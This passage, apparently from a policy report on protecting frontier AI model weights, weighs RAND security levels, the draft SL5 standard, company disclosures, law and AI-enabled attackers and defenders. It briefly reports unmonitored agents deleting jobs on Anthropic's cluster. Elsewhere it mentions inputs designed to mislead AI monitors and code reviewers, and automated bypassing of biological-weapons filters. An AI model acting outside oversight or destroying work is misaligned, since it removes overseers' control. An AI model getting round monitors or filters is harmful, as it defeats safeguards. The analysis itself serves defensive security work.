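| SL3 | No other organisation on machines that store weights | Partly met | Leased sites and whole racks have one tenant; Anthropic's partner requirements ask only for logical separation | Yes |
| SL3 | Cloud network reserved for sensitive data | Not met in ordinary cloud regions | Providers sell the models through their standard commercial clouds | Yes |
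| SL3 | No third-party service can access the weights | Not publicly known | On platforms such as Bedrock, the provider's software may handle decrypted weights | No |
| SL3 | Protection against insiders | Partly met | Anthropic requires two people to approve access, but excludes sophisticated insiders | Yes |
| SL4 | Four independent layers, with hardware behind the critical ones | Not met at every site | Trainium and current TPUs have no TEE | Yes |
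| SL4 | Physically separate storage, in at least a separate room | Partly met | Purpose-built sites could comply; ordinary cloud regions probably don't | Yes |
| SL4 | TEE that withstands physical attacks | Not met | AMD and Intel exclude such attacks, and researchers have carried them out with cheap equipment | No |
| SL4 | Key created in the TEE and stored only there | Not publicly known | NVIDIA's reference design keeps the key outside too, but owners don't publish their own designs | No |
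| SL4 | Only audited, signed code that cannot output the weights | Not publicly known | Anthropic has co-written such a design, which does not show that it uses one everywhere | No |

No condition gets a plain "met", partly because companies keep the details of their security secret. An assessor with inside access might change several of these verdicts, most easily at SL3.

The judgment on physical attacks would not change, because it depends on processors that anyone can buy. RAND requires confidential computing at SL4 only "when available", so an owner could argue that the condition does not apply until a suitable product exists. The deployment would still have to meet the other SL4 conditions, and separate rooms and four independent layers are hard to achieve in space rented in ordinary cloud regions.

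### The draft SL5 standard

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) shows how much further an owner would have to go to reach SL5. It assumes RAND's strongest class of attacker, OC5, which has about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a company whose models can almost automate AI research. The task force expects a model at that stage to be worth more for the company's own research than for sale to customers.

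The design has four main technical parts:

- The network for training and running protected models has no connection to any outside network.
- Within it, "weight enclaves" contain the machines that can read the weights. Each enclave is in a single facility and runs only tested, signed code.
- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks.
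- Accelerators control access to their own memory, so a compromised host machine cannot read it.

The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against radio signals and no wireless devices. Only people with the highest level of vetting may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.

Serving the public from commercial clouds breaks the first of these rules, because customers' prompts arrive over the internet and the draft says the protected network contains no publicly accessible components. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) had already listed whether inference could continue at all at SL5 as an open problem. RAND's August 2026 design permits limited connectivity, but RAND does not recommend the design for mass-market traffic either.

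The bandwidth cap would also be a problem. The draft assumes that a model is much larger than the output that must leave the enclave, and calls for other controls where it is not. The 1,000-unit example service sends out 2 terabytes of answers, the size of the whole model, every 23 hours. A company's own researchers could reduce their traffic by leaving out the model's intermediate reasoning or sending only a summary of results, but customers pay for full answers.

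Using several locations is easier. A company can have an enclave at each one, as long as no network connects the enclaves directly. A finished 2-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, so couriers could deliver each new version to 20 sites. Training one model across those sites would be much harder. The task force speculates about exchanging updates on disks once a day, but admits that distributed training may prove infeasible.

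Rented buildings add a staffing problem, because the provider's technicians would need a vetted escort. Keeping two vetted people on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees per site. For 20 sites that comes to about 170 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Current chips also fall short, because NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the main processor's TEE. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that attackers could combine several permitted operations to send out data that none of them could send alone. Ascend-CC, a research design, addresses this by having the accelerator's firmware check the order of operations, and it keeps the main processor out of the trusted computing base. Engineers could also merge many operations into a few larger ones that they have verified.

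An owner could follow the draft by keeping its strongest model in enclaves for internal research and selling weaker models through the clouds, since the draft explicitly allows lower-risk models outside the enclaves. This arrangement would not protect a frontier model that customers everywhere can use.

The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare. It leaves these larger questions open:

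- Can private companies vet staff well enough, or does the government have to take part?
- Can anyone reliably detect malicious material in the data that models receive?
- Can encrypted long-distance links withstand a leading state?
- Will suitable accelerators exist in time?

Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the site, and the task force isn't sure that this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

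### What the companies say about their own security

Anthropic has published the most about its plans. As of October 2026, its roadmap gives July 2027 as the target date for completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Outsiders can't measure progress against the full list because the public version is redacted. Anthropic describes roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which it will grade itself.

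The roadmap's security dates do not fit well with its timeline for AI capabilities. Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its main security target is several months later, and the SL5 option is at least a year away.

Confidential computing is not among Anthropic's headline goals. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. In April it chose two other projects, the isolated research environment and a method of verifying that answers come from the right weights. Anthropic could still be using confidential computing on its serving machines, but the choice suggests that full adoption was not close.

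Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The company placed sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), outside the scope of its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer meets that standard. This admission is stronger evidence than a claim of success would be, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

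OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed less that an assessor can use. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for trusted computing on AI accelerators, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. These aims do not establish what protects either company's weights today. The same paper describes Microsoft and OpenAI working together to bring confidential inference into production on Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic doing the same on AWS.

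Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the SL5 draft. Their names in the acknowledgements don't mean that they endorse it or that their employers have promised to follow it.

Outside audits are the scarcest evidence about weight security. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and, in its roadmap, to producing a policy proposal on the subject by 15 December 2026. The roadmap describes the evaluators' access as access to models and internal information. To judge a multi-cloud deployment, they would also need to enter the hosts' data centres and inspect machines there, which requires the hosts' consent.

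### Outside estimates

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. She said this was her own impression, since no company publishes its level. She also said some researchers still kept weights on laptops.

The estimates from late 2026 are only slightly higher. On 4 December the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's account of the article, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Another commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

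Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a limitation, but it doesn't show that the rating was too low, because outsiders can overlook hidden weaknesses as easily as hidden defences. The estimates may also draw on the same reviews or conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

These sources also rate whole companies, and a newly added host's security could be well below the company's average. Still, none of them places a company at SL4, and Anthropic's own risk report supports that part of the judgement.

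Rosen thinks the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, goes further and says the companies should "be required to do a lot more".

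### What the law requires

Existing law mostly requires companies to describe their security. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it a way to show that they comply.

The code requires a company to state which attackers its security should stop, including outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any others it should expect given what its models can do. This minimum resembles SL3, though the target can be higher. The code also lists specific measures, such as confidential computing where appropriate and a register of every device and location that stores weights. The register would be useful to an owner with nine hosts even if it were not required.

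California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders, but it sets no minimum level of security. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so this requirement does not cover a stolen model that the thief has not yet used.

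New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended broadening the definition of an incident to include unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which covers how it protects weights. Such a document can help an outsider spot a broken promise, but it is the company's own description, so an assessor can't count it as an audit.

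### What ordinary security certificates leave out

Cloud providers can show customers certificates for standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, but these give little evidence of how well model weights are protected. FAI compared widely used standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well in the environments they were written for but were not designed for AI training.

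One gap is in monitoring traffic inside the data centre. Conventional security focuses on data entering and leaving, but accelerators exchange huge volumes of data with one another over networks that have no obvious place to inspect it. Monitoring tools that suit an office network may be too slow for this traffic. Stopping a cluster to investigate an alarm is also expensive, so operators have a reason to wait.

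The standards also do not treat weights and checkpoints as a distinct kind of critical data. Because a checkpoint looks like a backup, an auditor may check only that it can be restored, even though a thief could run it as a model. The standards do not adequately cover management controllers or, outside classified settings, signals that leak from equipment.

FAI recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an existing standard, starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems. Thiergart and colleagues built the SL5 draft in much the same way. Until such additions are in common use, an owner should ask each host for evidence on particular risks, such as who can log in to the management controllers, rather than rely on the host's certificate.

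FAI studied only training sites with a single owner and tenant. It expects inference and other forms of ownership to complicate the problem, and serving a model from many clouds involves both.

### Attackers who use AI

In 2024, RAND defined its attackers by their people, time and money, but AI is making these a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Suppose a model could break into a hardened company network without human help for $200 an attempt (an invented figure).

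At about $200 per attempt, an OC1 amateur with $1,000 could afford five attempts, and an OC2 attacker with $10,000 could afford 50. A security certificate based on tests in which an older model always failed would become misleading as soon as a stronger model appeared.

Success on a simulated network would not prove that a real theft would be as easy, because such a test may have no active defenders and may use a model without its safeguards. Ordinary customers can't turn those safeguards off, but someone who had stolen a model's weights could remove them. A first theft is therefore more dangerous, because the stolen model could help with the next one.

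Reports of real attacks suggest that attackers already need fewer people. In its latest report on misuse of its models, *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic argues that the greater danger is that AI helps at every stage of an operation, not only with writing attack code, so attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Riley (2026) covered the report in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*.

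This undermines an assumption behind the lower levels. In 2024 RAND put the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and assumed that only capable states would have access to dozens. It warned that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against one with two, because the larger supply can defeat monitoring software and modest layers of defence. If AI can find zero-days cheaply, a criminal group may acquire as large a supply as RAND expected at OC4.

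Anthropic's August report associates new chains of zero-days with states and leaves those attacks out of scope. Once criminals can build similar chains, the company will have to defend against them, or its promise to stop most non-state attackers will lose much of its value.

AI makes some attacks easier than others. It can write convincing messages to trick an employee, which RAND suspected in 2024 would be one of its first uses in hacking, but it can't walk into a data centre or fit a device under a memory module. Measures against physical access therefore lose less of their effectiveness than those that depend on software flaws being rare.

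Assessors could replace the headcount in each level with a test. For example, a deployment might have to withstand an attack by the strongest available model, with its safeguards off and a $1 million budget, while the usual defenders are on duty. Assessors would date each result and repeat the test whenever a much stronger model appeared. This would measure resistance to hacking better than a count of specialists does, but bribery, spying and hardware attacks would still need separate tests.

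### What AI gives defenders

The owner of the weights can use the same models to find flaws first. It has some advantages over an attacker, since it can read the source code of its own programs, doesn't need to hide its tests and can start before a system goes live.

Even well-guarded systems have flaws that such tests can find. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported that Mythos identified weaknesses in highly sensitive systems within hours during a joint exercise with intelligence agencies. The official who described the exercise said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made the stronger claim that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's version is safer to rely on, because Warner was passing on what he had heard from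 the head of the National Security Agency.

AI companies can be breached too. In September, someone used Claude to break into ChatGPT as part of a programme for finding and reporting bugs (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*).

AI can also test defences more often than people can. Anthropic compared an automated system with human bug hunters at getting past the company's filters for biological-weapons questions. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days while the people had taken weeks or months. The result shows only that automated testing can outperform a bug bounty in one area, because getting past a filter is a different task from breaking into a data centre.

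AI may also improve monitoring. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Such a system could have caught the unmonitored agents that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster. But an attacker may try to deceive the monitor. Thiergart and colleagues warn of inputs designed to mislead AI code reviewers, and say that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

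On rented machines, getting a flaw fixed often takes longer than finding it. The owner of the weights can't freely attack a provider's hypervisor or control plane, so it needs permission in the contract or has to trust the provider to test them. It then has to wait for the fix, which can take months to reach a server. If AI finds flaws faster than hosts install updates, the number of known but unpatched flaws will grow.
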